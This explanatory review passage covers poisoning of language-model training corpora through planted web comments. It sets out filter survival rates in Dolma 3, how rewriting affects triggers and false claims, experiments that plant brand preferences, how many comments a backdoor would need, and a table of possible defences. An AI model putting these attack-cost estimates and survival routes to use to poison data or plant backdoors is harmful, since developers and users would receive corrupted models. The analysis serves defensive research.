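The pages were run through the filters of Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the Olmo 3 models. Rule-based filters kept 28.8% of the pages with planted comments, the English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained, so 5.5% survived all three. Pages with their original comments survived at a rate of 7.2%, so the planted text made little difference. Repeatedly revising the comments in response to the filters' results did not significantly improve survival either, probably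 because these filters apply to whole pages and a short comment is a small part of most pages.

The 0.13% is low mainly because most pages have no comments. A comment already on a page has about a 4% chance (0.719 × 0.055) of reaching the corpus.

Neither figure accounts for comments that site owners block or delete, or for pages the crawler doesn't revisit after someone posts a comment. If only one comment in ten stayed up and the crawler returned to half of those pages, an attacker would need 20 times as many comments. Graf's team tested posting only on its own WordPress installation, with default settings. WordPress runs 85% of the comment pages the team found.

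HALFLIFE also treats every page with comments as open to an attacker. In a separate count of 372,883 such pages, 84,429 (23%) accepted comments without an account. If the same proportion applies to the main sample, the 0.13% falls to 0.03% for an attacker who doesn't register accounts.

Survival rates could be quite different in other corpora. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same pages through three text extractors and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, only 39% survived with more than one. The team recommends combining several extractors, which increased usable text by up to 71%. Combining extractors would also give a planted comment several chances to get through.

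### Why advertisements fail

Graf's team found that text outsiders place on other people's pages through advertising networks doesn't reach a corpus. In Common Crawl's copies of 330,567 pages with advertising, 92.9% of about a million advertising slots were empty placeholders, and none held a text advertisement. A script normally fills these slots when a reader opens the page, but the crawler doesn't run scripts.

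A crawler that runs scripts collects little more ad text. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, 76% of the ad slots held a frame, which displays a separate page from the advertiser's network inside the main one. The browser keeps the frame's contents out of the main page's text. Another 5.6% of slots had text in the page itself, but this was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code. The study did not cover sponsored articles or advertisements that a site's owner places directly, and these may well be in the page's text.

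### Could comments outweigh Wikipedia?

Graf's team points out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. But the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, not of documents in the finished corpus.

Figures from *Olmo 3* allow a rough correction. The rule-based and English filters kept about 15% of its 252.6 billion documents. If the quality filter then keeps 47% of these, as it did for pages with planted comments, about 7% of the crawl remains. The share of remaining pages with a planted comment would be

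0.13% / 7.2% ≈ 1.9%,

or nearly 30 times Wikipedia's share.

This makes comments look more dangerous, but it assumes an attempt on every crawled page. In a snapshot of 2.16 billion pages, 3.4% is about 73 million comments. Matching Wikipedia's 0.067% would take about 2.6 million. Those numbers are for one snapshot. In a corpus built from 104 snapshots, comments posted in 2026 would make up a much smaller share, because they can't appear in older captures.

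An attacker couldn't rewrite all of Wikipedia either. Carlini's 6.5% of articles would be only about 0.004% of Dolma 3's documents. Wikipedia's share also varies between corpora. Zhang and colleagues put it at 4.3% of the data for an earlier OLMo model, and estimated that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that corpus through Wikipedia alone. Document counts don't show how much text is planted, since a page with just one short planted comment counts as poisoned.

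### How many comments would a backdoor need?

Graf's team combines its estimate with the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. If attempts succeeded on 0.13% of pages, getting 250 comments into a corpus would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, of which only about 6,300 would have comments.

However, Souly's documents averaged about 1,700 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50. So 250 comments would contain only 3% as much planted text as 250 of Souly's documents. Matching the total would take 8,400 surviving comments, or about 210,000 posted ones. It is not clear whether the attack would need closer to 250 surviving comments or 8,400. Souly's results suggest that the number of separate examples matters, but nobody has tested the attack with examples this short.

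The two studies also used different kinds of text. Graf's survival rate is for fluent questions and answers, whereas Souly's main backdoor used random tokens. Zhang's team expects that filters for improbable text could catch gibberish but would probably miss planted opinions, which read like normal English.

### What does rewriting remove?

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in a cleaner style before training on them. Graf's team tested whether planted text survives this rewriting. The team took pages that had passed the filters, added one of four kinds of planted text, and had GPT-4o mini rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

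| Planted text | What the team looked for afterwards | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeated prompt after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The answer's content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

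Rewriting therefore looks like a good defence against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters. It is a poor defence against false claims, because a rewriting model is supposed to preserve meaning. It could make the surviving claims easier to learn, since varied wording helps models recall facts.

The team tested one rewriting model and did not train new models on the results. Rewriting trillions of tokens takes a lot of computing power. If a builder keeps the original pages alongside the rewritten ones, the triggers stay in the corpus.

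### Do planted preferences survive post-training?

Graf's team also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one brand over another, for example Citroën over Renault. For each pair of brands it wrote 60 short exchanges, used 40 in training and kept 20 for testing. The score was how often a model rated the answer favouring the planted brand as more likely than the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows the increase over a clean model, in percentage points:

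| Parameters | 0.001% planted, base model | 0.001%, after post-training | 0.1% planted, base model | 0.1%, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

When planted text made up 0.001% of the training data, the largest base model chose the planted brand 63.7% of the time instead of 52.5%. After post-training, that gap fell from 11.2 points to 2.3, which could be noise given how few test questions there were. With a hundred times as much planted text, the gap after post-training was still only 2.6 points.

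The effect of the lowest dose grew with model size, perhaps because the larger models trained on more text, and therefore on more planted text. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both trained on roughly 270,000 planted tokens, and their preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points. This suggests that the amount of planted text matters more than its share of the training data, as with backdoors, although the two models also differed in size.

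The estimated risk depends heavily on whether the amount of poisoned text or its share of the training data matters. For the largest model, 0.001% of the training data was about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments. If the amount matters, an attacker would need to post about 260,000 comments, since only 4% survive filtering. If the share matters, poisoning a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take about 76 million posted comments.

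The preferences that Zhang's team planted were more persistent, lasting through two stages of post-training, the second of which taught the models to favour better answers. The amount of planted text doesn't explain the difference, since Graf's largest model, at the same 0.1%, trained on about 50 times as much planted text for each comparison. The two teams used different post-training data, which may matter more.

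Graf's team warns in its paper's introduction that undoing pretraining poisoning may require retraining a model from scratch. The team's results suggest otherwise for preferences, since a short round of ordinary post-training removed most of the shift without targeting it. The warning is more plausible for a backdoor that the developer doesn't know about. Zhang's gibberish backdoor survived post-training, and standard tests would probably miss it because the poisoned models wrote as normally as clean ones without the trigger.

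Training on correct text may also limit the damage from false claims. *Layer of Truth* reports that models given further training preferred the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when a tenth of the text was false, and 27% to 33% of the time when half was. The changes often came suddenly after long periods of stability, so a check midway through training could be falsely reassuring.

### Which defences would work?

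| Defence | What it would catch | Main cost or gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplicating whole pages | Copies of a planted page | Misses one comment repeated on different pages | Tested on comments, with no effect on survival |
| Deleting repeated passages | Identical comments | Misses varied wording | Not tested on planted comments |
| Removing or filtering comments separately | Most planted comments | Loses useful answers | Not tested |
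| Comparing snapshots | New text on old pages | Flags every active discussion | Not tested |
| Giving less weight to pages with open comment forms | Comments on those pages | Penalises good articles too | Not tested |
| Blocking domains | Known propaganda sites | Misses copies elsewhere | In use, but effect on models not measured |

Deduplication failed in Graf's test because it compared whole pages, and the same comment under two different articles doesn't make the articles near-duplicates. A search for repeated passages would be better at finding identical comments. But the average planted comment was close to the 50-token minimum that Lee and colleagues used, and lowering the minimum would delete a larger number of ordinary phrases.

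Deduplication across snapshots could affect whether planted text survives, which Graf's single-snapshot sample couldn't show. A 1,000-word article with a new 37-word comment has a Jaccard similarity of about 0.96 with its earlier captures, so MinHash would almost certainly put them in one cluster. If there are ten earlier captures and the builder keeps one of the eleven versions at random, the comment has a 1 in 11 chance of staying. If the builder keeps the newest, as the Olmo team did, the comment stays. Keeping the oldest would remove the comment, but also every correction the site's owner has made since that capture.

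The most direct defence is to treat comments separately. A builder could drop them during text extraction or apply a stricter filter to them alone, so that a comment isn't judged by the quality of the article above it. But readers write much of the useful text. The forum post about descaling an espresso machine, for example, is a reply to someone's question, so a program that removed all replies would remove it.

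Comparing snapshots would show which text is new, so a dataset builder could hold it back until site owners have had time to delete spam. This method resembles Carlini's proposal for Wikipedia, but it depends on someone moderating the page. On an abandoned blog, a planted comment could stay up through any waiting period. And when a page is new to the crawler, there is no earlier snapshot to compare it with.

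A filter based on provenance could give less weight to pages where anyone can comment without an account, but it would do nothing about false claims on an attacker's own site. Carlini's team raises the idea of trusting material only if it appears on many websites. For text, scraper sites undermine this rule, because they can copy a single false article to dozens of domains without anyone confirming it. The rule would also exclude legitimate pages that appear on only one site, such as a village council's minutes.

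Site owners could stop some comments before a crawler saves them by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, or moderating. Of the pages that accepted comments without an account, 79% used WordPress, so changing WordPress's default settings could do more than many separate decisions by site owners.

Blocking is the only defence in the table that a developer has used specifically against propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues removed blacklisted domains, including sites that Latvia's media regulator restricts, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in TildeOpen's Russian training text. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics based on which words tended to occur together, and dropped topics with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT people. This removed about 5% of Russian documents.

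That second step catches copies on unlisted domains, which a blacklist misses. But it selects by subject, so it also removes ordinary history pages and accurate Russian reporting on the war. This leaves the model with fewer reliable Russian pages on the topics where propaganda is most common. The team applied the topic filter only to Russian, so an article translated into another language and posted on an unlisted domain could still get through.

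Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers put harmless backdoors into their own large training runs at known rates, then check which ones still work in the finished model. The same approach could test defences more cheaply. Researchers could add 1,000 harmless, traceable comments to saved web pages and run the full set of filters with and without a defence. At the survival rate Graf's team measured, about 40 comments would remain without the defence, enough to detect one that halves that number.
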